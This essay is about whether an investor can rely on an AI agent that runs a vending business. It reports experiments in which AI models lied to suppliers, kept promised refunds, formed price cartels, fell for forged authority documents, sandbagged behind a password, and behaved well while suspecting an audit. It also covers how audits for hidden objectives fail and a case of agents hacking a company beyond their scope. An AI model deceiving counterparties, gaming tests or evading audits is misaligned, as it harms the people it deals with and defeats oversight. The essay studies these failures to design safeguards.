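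Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It handed out many discount codes, cut prices it had already quoted, and gave away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned its 25% staff discount, given that about 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This broken promise doesn't fit the condition G ≤ p(S + V). The discounts cost the shop money, so its gain from breaking the promise, G, was negative. Under that condition, the shop should have kept its promise even without a bond.

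### A manager and a checklist

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They also gave Claudius a customer database, a stock list showing what each item had cost, and payment links so that it could collect the money before ordering (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, December 2025). It still could not pay suppliers itself and had to go through a human for every purchase.

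Claudius also got a boss, a second AI agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved or refused financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up an item's full price each time.

Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. If a second AI supervises the operator, an investor should ask whether both run on the same model, because an argument that fools one would then probably fool the other.

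A required procedure worked better. Before quoting a price or a delivery date, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic, so the shop could keep to them. The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss, even as it expanded to New York and London.

People could still manipulate the agents. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. In a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation backed his choice. Claudius believed him, got confused about what the vote was for, and declared an employee called Mihir the company's actual CEO, so the organisers had to take back control.

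Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system. The operator there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. At one point Claudius passed on an official-looking document in which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's powers. Seymour accepted it, and everything in the machine became free.

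A few lines of code could have blocked both takeovers by making the program that controls prices accept a change of management only with a digital signature from a known key. A forged document would then have had no effect, even if the model treated it as genuine.

### A simulated year with $500

Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, before it set up the office shop with Anthropic. It later drew on its experience with real machines to make a messier simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. The run ends early if the model misses that fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the goods, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

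The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. The model's instructions make maximizing profits and the bank balance the primary goal and include the line "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". People discussing the Claude results also quote a blunter instruction to "do whatever it takes".

Keeping a promise does not in itself raise that score. Every refund lowers the balance, and so would a payment to an investor. A good reputation is worth nothing on the last day, because the business stops on a known date.

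When Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model finished with about $8,018 on average. It promised some customers refunds and then kept the money. Claude World, a site that summarized the runs, quotes the model's end-of-year review, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

It misled suppliers too. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had been ordering from competitors. The supplier gave it 40% off. It also cited rival quotes for chips that appeared nowhere in the simulation.

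In the Arena version of the test, several models run machines at the same location. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 wrote to a competitor that it and another operator were "aligning on $2.50 for standard items" and $3 for water, and asked the competitor to join them. According to Futurism, the model also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

Price-fixing is illegal in most real markets, but it shows the models making and enforcing agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. The model told one competitor that it had deeper reserves, and in one run it noted that the arrangement had held. This is weak but useful evidence that future losses can influence such operators, which is V's role in the condition.

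### Newer models and their lies

Language models often misremember prices, so a false figure is not necessarily a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows it made up the number on purpose. The September post gives these results for recent models.

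| Model | Average final balance | Conduct Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

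One of Opus 5.5's lies shows how the test separates deceit from error. The model was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. Grok 4.7 went further. Its deceit can't have been a slip of memory, because it wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from the suppliers who had sent them.

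An AI operator can be both honest and profitable. GPT-6 Astra beat every other model in the table without lying. Andon Labs also found none of the earlier Claude models' lies in Opus 4.8's runs, but Opus 4.8 made much less money, mainly because of poor judgement. It accepted worse prices, often left its machine mostly empty, and sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run. An investor therefore can't infer an operator's honesty from its profits, or the reverse.

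These samples are small, however. A model that lies in 39% of its simulated years would still have about a 5% chance of completing six years without a lie.

### The shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by an AI agent called Luna. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chose the products and set the prices. Luna also advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and dealt with vendors. Human attendants greeted customers and restocked the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

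Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs, not Luna, signed the three-year lease on the premises. Luna started with a budget of $100,000, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The landlord and the staff therefore have promises from a company with human owners, much as Polsia's investors had Cera's signature.

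That arrangement mattered because Luna made mistakes. It ordered too many candles and once scheduled nobody to work, according to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. An empty shop costs the business a day's sales, but the workers' pay is guaranteed even when Luna makes mistakes. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely, so an investor relying on Luna's forecast would have been more optimistic than the founders were.

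Local artists may be in a weaker position than the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's voice, mentions consignment deals. In a typical consignment deal, an artist leaves work with a shop and receives a share of the price after it sells. The post doesn't give Luna's terms, but the artist usually has to rely on the shop's count of what it sold. The vending investor has the same problem with card sales, but the artist can at least walk in and see whether her work is still on the shelf.

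### Unable, persuaded or unwilling

Suppose the vending operator owes the investor 6 this month and she receives nothing. The operator may have sent the money to an account that doesn't exist, as Claudius told its customers to do. A caller may have persuaded it that the investor had changed her bank details. Or it may have decided to keep the 6, as Opus 4.6 did with refunds. Each case needs a different remedy.

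Penalties don't stop honest mistakes, so failures caused by incapacity call for prevention. This works well when the task is simple enough to take away from the model. For example, if the smart contract forwards the investor's 30%, the model can't send the money to an address it made up. Tasks that the model has to keep, such as estimating delivery times, need compulsory checks like those in the second phase of Project Vend. Some mistakes will still get through, so the investor also needs compensation. She could require the company to keep a few months' payments in escrow for this purpose.

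Manipulation also has to be prevented, but the limits must hold even when the model sincerely believes it should make an exception. Gong's spending caps and lists of approved payees would hold, as long as changes to them take effect only after a delay. A $500 cap on payments to new suppliers would have blocked Opus 4.8's $9,000 membership. A person should approve unusual requests without relying on the model's account of them. The company's bond can repay the investor, but it won't deter the swindler, who has nothing at stake in it.

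Insiders can also use manipulation to hide theft. A founder's friend could talk the AI operator into selling him goods at half price, and the founder could then blame the AI for being gullible. The investor's contract should therefore treat any sale below cost to a connected person as a breach, no matter who persuaded whom.

Deterrence is meant for an operator that chooses to break its word. There is some evidence that the chance of getting caught affects what these models do. Opus 4.8 declined one invitation to collude, saying it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought it generally refused such invitations out of fear of the consequences rather than on ethical grounds. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, but it would not commit insurance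 fraud even when the testers tried to induce it.

Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one test. If the guess is right, independent records of card sales would protect the investor both by raising p in the condition and by putting hidden sales among the acts the model tends to avoid. But a model that avoids only detectable breaches will still commit the others, which favours having code take the investor's share wherever it can.

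An investor usually can't tell which of the three happened. Even Andon Labs, which had the models' reasoning, notes and emails, needed a special rule to separate lies from errors. The bond should therefore pay out when a payment is late, without requiring anyone to prove intent. The company would sometimes pay for an honest mistake, and it might ask for a larger share of the profits in return, but the parties would avoid a long dispute over intent. The reason for the late payment still matters afterwards, when they decide whether to replace the model, restrict what strangers can tell it, or increase the bond.

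### When the model knows it is a game

The obvious objection to the Vending-Bench results is that nobody was really cheated. A well-behaved model could reasonably lie in a game whose only stated aim is to finish with the most money, just as honest people bluff at poker. Agents in the Arena were under more pressure because they faced shutdown if they underperformed, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page that summarizes Anthropic's safety documentation.

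The models sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The Cambridge ethicist Henry Shevlin told Sky News (*Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026) that current models understand their situation well, including when someone is testing them. He thought publicly available versions were less likely to scheme like this, because developers test and train them further.

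The instruction is a weaker excuse than the simulation. Investors want profits, so an owner could easily give a real operator a similar order, and the order did not tell the model to lie. It is also unclear whether a model always behaves worse when it suspects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

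A simulation could overstate a model's dishonesty, because the victims aren't real, or understate it, because the model may behave better in what looks like a test. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't settle which effect is larger. Its reviewers judged that awareness of being in a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

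Suspecting a test can also make an operator worse at its job. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 with $9,628, while the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had $16,484. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' explanation that the model remembered the paper describing the benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also placed only small orders and so missed the wholesale discounts, though Andon Labs thought this caution accounted for only part of the poor score.

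A deployed operator could make the opposite mistake and believe a real business is a simulation. If the vending company's model decided that its investor was part of a test, Fable 5's argument for skipping payments would apply to her too. Telling the model that she is real might not help, since a simulation could include the same statement.

The simulated runs show that some current models can deceive a supplier or withhold a refund without anyone ordering them to, which is reason enough for the investor to plan for such behavior. The runs do not measure how likely her own operator is to hide card sales. Even the real shops are an imperfect guide, because people watched them closely and many of the customers worked at AI companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms.

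Andon Labs could add an investor to Vending-Bench to test more directly whether an AI operator keeps its word to one. The model would owe the investor 30% of sales and report those sales itself, with an independent record of card payments in some runs but not others. If the model underpaid much more often without the record, the difference would roughly measure how much the record protects the investor. The result would still apply to only one model under one set of instructions, and a goal that stays hidden in ordinary use might also stay hidden in a simulated year.

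## Auditing a model with a hidden objective

If experts could examine an AI operator before the investor pays and reliably rule out a hidden objective, she could accept a smaller bond and check on the company less often. Researchers test such audits by training a model to pursue a secret goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. The auditors have had some impressive successes, but they also miss a lot.

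### A model that wrote for its grader

Marks and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's secret goal concerned how developers train chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot to score well on a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models have biases, which a chatbot can exploit to score higher without giving better answers.

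Training gave the model this goal in three stages, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe and largely repeat:

1. The researchers trained the model on artificial documents about 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models liked answers that ended by recommending a film.
2. They trained it to exploit most of the biases and hide its reason for doing so, but left a few biases out of this stage.
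3. They trained it to resist questioning about its goal.

The replica, which Sheshadri and colleagues built from an openly available model, also exploited the biases left out of the second stage. It had read about these biases but had not been rewarded for using them, so it seems to have learned the general goal of pleasing reward models rather than a set of habits. One of the 52 biases was against answers that admit flaws in this type of training, so hiding this goal also helped the replica achieve it.

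An operator with this goal might never steal from the vending investor but still write her cheerful monthly letters regardless of how the machines were doing, because those get good ratings.

### Why the fourth team failed

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing what its goal was. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into patterns people can sometimes interpret. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the goal.

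The training data included the documents about reward models, so a team that searched it would probably find the explanation. The fourth team had to get the explanation from a model that had learned to withhold it. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated questioner to try to make the replica confess, but this almost always failed, even when the questioner already had the secret.

Auditors can sometimes get around this by having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue a text that describes "the assistant" in the third person. Marks and colleagues found that the first method revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Neither worked on the replica. Both methods require control over the raw text that the model receives, which a commercial chat service may not allow.

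One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters, because the team may have been unlucky. AI agents can attempt the same audit many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic reports that its agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success, which fits the obvious explanation that the fourth team failed because it lacked them. But the researchers had used this audit to develop the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

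### Newer tests and their detection rates

A later study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. One group of models admitted its behaviour in about 51% of tests before this training, and in only about 2% after the stronger version of it. An AI agent then questioned each model and guessed its hidden behaviour.

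*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that conceal how capable they are. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained two such models and three harmless ones, and another team tried to tell them apart. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

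| Test | Auditor and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | AI agent, chat only | Found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench | AI agent, chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| AuditBench, hardest group of models | AI agent, average over the tools | 22.2% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Human team, 160 person-hours | Classified 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | Same team, 80 more hours and permission to train the models | 2 of 5 |
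| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent, up to two hours | 5 of 5 |

Even the 58% success rate depends on lenient scoring. The agent made ten guesses about each model, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. An investor who received ten guesses would not know which one to believe. Every AuditBench model also had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

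In their first 160 hours, Taylor and colleagues' auditors raised false alarms about all three harmless models and missed one of the two they should have flagged. The opposing team had given the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. Few companies would do that to their own operator, but ordinary models also have plenty of quirks, and an auditor who treats each quirk as a warning will turn the investor away from sound companies.

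The perfect score in the last row came from an easier task, since the saboteurs didn't try to hide. Even so, the AI agent working alone identified only one of the three. It averaged its findings over about 2,100 test conversations, which obscured the few damning findings among many that were merely strange. The human auditor found the damning ones by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

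In AuditBench, the most useful tool had the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse, and on the hardest models no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This seems at odds with the original game, where access to the model's internals mattered so much. One likely reason for the difference is that none of AuditBench's tools searched the training data. The auditing agent also often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so better auditors might learn more from the same access.

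### Planted goals and unplanned ones

In all these tests, someone planted the secret on purpose. An investor is more likely to face a goal that arose by accident during training, so the detection rates may not carry over.

Planted goals can be easier to find because researchers usually plant them by training a finished model further on examples that all concern one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this extra training changes the model's internal activity even when it reads unrelated text. An AI auditor that could compare the activity before and after the extra training was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces. A goal that developed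 gradually over a model's whole training might leave no such trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by training the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models in several ways. Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so differences in how easily auditors could detect it came from the training. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's ordinary training, and usually much harder when one model had picked them up by imitating another. Both methods seem closer to how an accidental goal might arise, but a small model's preference for Italian food is very different from a plan to hide card sales.

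However, concealment may be easier to detect when a model develops it without being trained to. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained concealment directly into their models, which therefore didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided by itself to hide something might have to work out how, and an auditor could read that reasoning. Automated audits have also found behaviour nobody planted, including some that Anthropic described when it released Claude 4. But there is no complete list of a model's accidental goals, so nobody can count the ones an audit missed.

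Unplanned misconduct is possible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test rather than working for customers (Axios, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, 2026), but they still acted against a real company, far outside their authorised scope.

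### When the model suspects an audit

Even a skilled auditor with full access can only observe what a model does during the audit. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' test conversations, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur's written reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage and included the question "Is this real or a test?" According to that reasoning, refusing in a test might earn the saboteur more trust and more freedom to do damage later. It then refused, as a loyal model would have done.

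The auditors identified this saboteur because they could read its reasoning. If they had seen only its actions, they would have counted the refusal in its favour. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model that recognises an audit could behave well during it and sabotage its owner afterwards. If half of the models with a hidden objective did this, an audit that would otherwise catch 58% of them would catch only 29%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when a line in its prompt identified the task as a benchmark, which suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour substantially.

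An investor has one advantage over a laboratory because she can test the operator inside a real business, where a refund request from her friend looks like any other. *PROBE* (2026) describes an automated auditor that, like the friend, sees only what a customer sees, while separate checking programs also see the agent's private instructions and the tools it uses. For the vending company, an independent checker could hold the operator's logs and compare them with what the operator told the test customers.

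Such tests can still miss a breach if the temptation seldom comes up. *PROBE* notes that how often a check finds a violation depends partly on how often the situation it covers occurs. Test customers might learn a lot about refunds, but they can't easily give the operator a chance to keep 40 of the investor's money.

An audit can also miss an operator that treats the investor differently from everyone else. Some of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with other people. An auditor using ordinary chat rarely noticed this. In one set of these models, the auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts once it could have the model write users' messages, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investor's testers should therefore not say that they are testing for her.

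### What a clean audit is worth

The vending company probably rents its model from a provider and has neither the weights nor the training data, so by default the investor is in the same position as the fourth team. She could do better only if other people gave her more access.

| Access | Who can grant it | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with the operator as a customer | Nobody needs to | See how it treats ordinary people |
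| Its prompt and activity logs | The company | Read its instructions and compare its statements with its actions |
| Raw text completion | The provider | Use the tool that worked best in AuditBench |
| Weights and training data | The provider | Look for the source of a behaviour and compare versions |

She should insist on the prompt and logs, which the company can easily hand over. A provider is unlikely to open its training data to someone who is investing 100 in vending machines. She might instead rely on an audit the provider has already done, preferably one that outsiders have reviewed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misconduct, and METR reviewed the report independently. That is reassuring about catastrophes,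 but it doesn't cover card sales, and it applies to the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025.

Suppose 10 in every 100 operators have a hidden objective that would cost the investor 40, and her auditor catches 58% of them and never flags an operator without one. About 94 operators pass, and about four of those have a hidden objective. If she funds only operators that pass, the chance that she funds one with a hidden objective drops from 10% to about 4.5%, and her expected loss from 4 to about 1.8. The chance would drop only to about 8% if the auditor caught 22.2%, the detection rate for AuditBench's hardest models.

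If the auditor also wrongly accuses a fifth of the 90 sound operators, it will accuse 18 sound operators and about six unsound ones. Only about a quarter of its accusations would then be right, so the investor should treat an accusation as a reason to look further.

On these figures, the better audit is worth about 2.2 on an investment of 100, which would rarely pay for an expert's time. It makes more sense for investors to share the cost, since thousands of companies may run on the same model. The audit would not change G, p or S in the condition G ≤ p(S + V). It would mainly help the investor judge whether the operator is likely to respond to a bond at all, and she would still need the bond to compensate her in the cases the audit missed.

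### Changing the model or the prompt after funding

A clean audit applies only to the version of a model that was audited. Treutlein and colleagues' two harmless models and three saboteurs all came from the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and differed only in some later training. Clearing one of the harmless models would have given an auditor no grounds for trusting the other four.

The vending company needs 25 months to repay its investor, and providers often retire models sooner than that. The shop in Anthropic's office ran on three different Claude models in 2025. If the contract doesn't cover the model's retirement, the company will presumably switch to whatever the provider offers next, and the investor's audit will be of a model that no longer runs the company. She can't assume that the newer model will be more honest. In Andon Labs' simulations, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 went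 back to lying after Opus 4.8 had been more honest.

A change to the prompt can matter just as much, and the owner can make one in seconds. AuditBench gave some models a hidden behaviour by training them on documents about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The behaviour appeared when the prompt told the model it was PRISM-4. The prompt did not mention the behaviour, so an investor who read it would have seen nothing wrong.

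Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A dishonest founder could similarly train a model to report sales honestly until a certain phrase appears in its prompt, then add the phrase once the investor has paid. The model's weights would be unchanged since the audit, so an attestation would reveal the added phrase only if it covered the prompt as well as the model.

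The investor should therefore require her consent to such changes in the contract. The contract would name the exact model version and include a hash of the prompt, and the company would promise not to change either without her agreement. The owner has to make this promise, because the owner controls the prompt and chooses the provider.

This term is much easier to enforce than a promise that the operator will have good motives. Even specialists with the training data sometimes fail to identify a model's secret goal, so the investor would struggle to prove that a model hid sales because of one. She may need only the provider's billing records to prove that the company switched models in March. The contract can treat an unapproved change as a breach in itself and make the company forfeit part of its bond, whether or not the new model has done any harm.

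A right of consent also lets the investor extort better terms. If the provider is about to shut the old model down, she could refuse every replacement until the company raises her share from 30% to 40%. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on a test in advance and require her to accept any model that passes. The test would cover the conduct she cares about, such as whether the operator reports card sales correctly when a false report would be profitable. An independent tester should keep the exact questions secret, or the company could choose or adjust a model to pass them.

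*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model that has had extra training with the one it came from, to isolate unusual differences in behaviour. Examining only these differences could make repeat audits cheaper when the company adjusts its existing model, but probably not when it moves to a different provider, because the two models would have no common starting point.

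The contract also needs a rule for the period when no approved model is available. The company could keep restocking the machines from its existing suppliers at current prices and have a person approve any other payment. It might lose some sales, but the investor would still receive its share, and the company would have a reason to find a suitable replacement quickly. A company that runs an openly published model on its own servers can avoid forced retirement of its model, though strangers could then practise manipulating a copy of it.

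Requiring consent for every edit to the prompt would be impractical, because the owner may need to change it whenever a product sells out. The parties could let the owner edit product lists and opening hours freely, and require consent for changes to instructions about payments, reports and spending. But a language model processes the whole prompt together, so an instruction in the product list could make it ignore the rules on reporting. The company should therefore send every edit to the investor or her auditor, even those that don't need consent, and rerun a few of the agreed tests after each one.

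## Proof-Carrying Contracts: checking each action before it runs

Auditors try to predict how an operator will behave. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes checking every action before it runs, so that no prediction is needed. An AI agent must attach to each action it requests a mathematical proof that the action cannot break the agreed terms. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

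When a model makes proposals and a short program holds the keys, somebody has to write that program's rules in advance for every kind of request. With an Airlock, the parties write down only the conditions that must remain true, and the agent has to work out why its next action would keep them true.

### Why the untrusted side writes the proof

The idea comes from research on operating systems in the 1990s. A program runs faster inside the core of an operating system, but a faulty or malicious one can do great damage there. In Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, the operating system publishes a safety policy, and the program's author must supply a formal proof that the code obeys it. Once the system has checked the proof, it can run the program without monitoring it.

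In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula explains that the host needs to trust only the simple program that checks proofs and its own safety policy. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program.

The untrusted side finds the proof, which can take a lot of work. Checking the proof is quick, much as a solved sudoku is easy to check.

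Necula's proof covers a complete program before it starts. An AI agent has no complete program to examine, because it reads the result of one step before choosing the next. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore ask for a separate proof with each use of a tool, such as booking a room or sending a document. If the proof fails, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason, so it can correct the proof or try something else.

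### The travel contract

The paper's main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency runs the agent for its own profit, and the family cannot inspect it. The contract has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | Conditions that must hold at every instant | Commit at most €2,000, including fees; send the passport only to the consulate; book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
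| Custody | Things the Airlock holds, so that the agent cannot use them directly | The passport and a €300 escrow, separate from the travel budget |
| Expert | A procedure, fixed at signing, whose verdict counts as true | An AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews |
| Goal | What completes the job | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Settlement | What happens once the agent proves the goal | The Airlock pays the €300 to the agency |
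| Termination | How the contract ends otherwise | The Airlock refunds the €300 if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

In the sample session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260 because that hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is well within the budget, but the Belvedere has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the booking satisfies the clauses, and the Airlock refuses it. The agent asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try for a better one but gets the same 5, because the Airlock records each verdict and returns it whenever the agent repeats the question.

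The agent then gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and requests a booking for the first night at up to €900. This time the proof succeeds and the Airlock makes the booking.

Later the agent receives an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to another address. The agent is fooled and tries to comply. The Airlock blocks the action because the recipient is not the consulate, and it can do this without detecting the trick. Freysa's winning player got the money by persuading a model, but persuading this agent doesn't change what the Airlock allows.

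### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock keeps a record of the facts that matter to the contract, such as the money committed, the hotels booked and the people who have received the passport. Call this record s, and write C(s) when it satisfies all the clauses. Each tool also comes with a model, a description of every record that could arise while the tool is running. Write D(a, s, s′) if action a, starting from s, could lead to s′. The agent must prove that

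for every s′, if D(a, s, s′) then C(s′)

It must also prove that the model allows at least one s′. Without this requirement, an action that the model doesn't describe would pass, because a claim about every possible outcome is trivially true when there are no outcomes. The agent sees only part of the record (the passport's contents stay hidden from it), so the proof must hold for every record consistent with what the agent can see.

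For the Aurora booking, the commitments are €0 before the booking and €900 after it. Both are below €2,000, the rating of 8 is above 7, and the booking doesn't send the passport anywhere. A fixed limit of €600 a night would also have kept spending within the budget, but it would have blocked the €900 room. The budget clause allows the room, and the agent can still book the other two nights at €500 each, for a total of €1,900.

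Conditions also change between the agent's actions, so the Airlock regularly runs its own control routine, which can wait, correct a problem or end the contract. In another of the paper's examples, an agent rents cloud computers on a budget. Say the budget is 100, the computers cost up to 10 an hour, and shutting them down takes half an hour. If the routine runs once an hour, it can safely wait only while the bill is at most 85, because another hour plus the shutdown could cost 15. Above 85, it has to shut the computers down.

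The record may change while the agent is writing a proof. The agent therefore states how many runs of the control routine its proof allows for, and the Airlock rejects the request if more runs than that have passed.

### What the theorems guarantee

The commitment theorem covers every agent and every possible sequence of requests and proofs. If s(t) is the record at time t, then

C(s(t)) holds at every time t from the start of the contract until it closes

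The control routine starts the contract only if the clauses hold. For each later step, a checked proof shows that if the clauses hold when the step begins, they hold throughout it. The clauses therefore continue to hold from one step to the next. This argument covers every request the agent could send, so it applies whether the agent is honest, confused or working for someone else.

If the Airlock prevents a breach, G in the condition G ≤ p(S + V) falls to zero, so the investor doesn't have to guess at the operator's motives, such as whether it values a bond. The same check stops honest errors. An operator that invented a payment account, as Claudius did, could not send money there if a clause limited payments to approved accounts.

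The completion theorem concerns how the contract ends. It can fail to start, settle or terminate, and at most one of these can happen. Moreover,

if settlement starts at time t, then Goal(s(t)) holds

The agency cannot collect its €300 until the agent has proved that the job is complete, after which the family cannot withhold the money. In the logo deal, a seller could have lost payment because the buyer's agent crashed before approving the work. Here the seller's agent can prove completion by itself if the evidence is in the record. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination also starts by then, though the bank could still fail to complete the transfer.

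None of this makes the agent do any work. If the agent books nothing for 30 days, it breaks no clause, and the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. The refund also covers only the money in escrow. If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked the hotels, the family may still owe the hotels up to €2,000.

Both theorems are about the Airlock's record, and the family cares about its real bank account. To get from one to the other, Ciliberto and colleagues add two conditions. The record must remain a true description of the world, and any world that fits a compliant record must be safe in the sense the parties intended. If w is the state of the world, the second condition is

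if s describes w and C(s) holds, then Safe(w) holds

A computer has checked the definitions and proofs in Proof-Carrying Contracts using Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The paper does not yet measure how often real agents can find the proofs in time, or what that would cost, and it acknowledges that the method's usefulness depends on this. No general procedure can decide every statement that a contract might require an agent to prove.

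### What the parties still have to trust

The guarantees hold for any agent, but they depend on everything around it.

| What the parties rely on | What must be true | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs of the right statement | The agent changes what the statement means |
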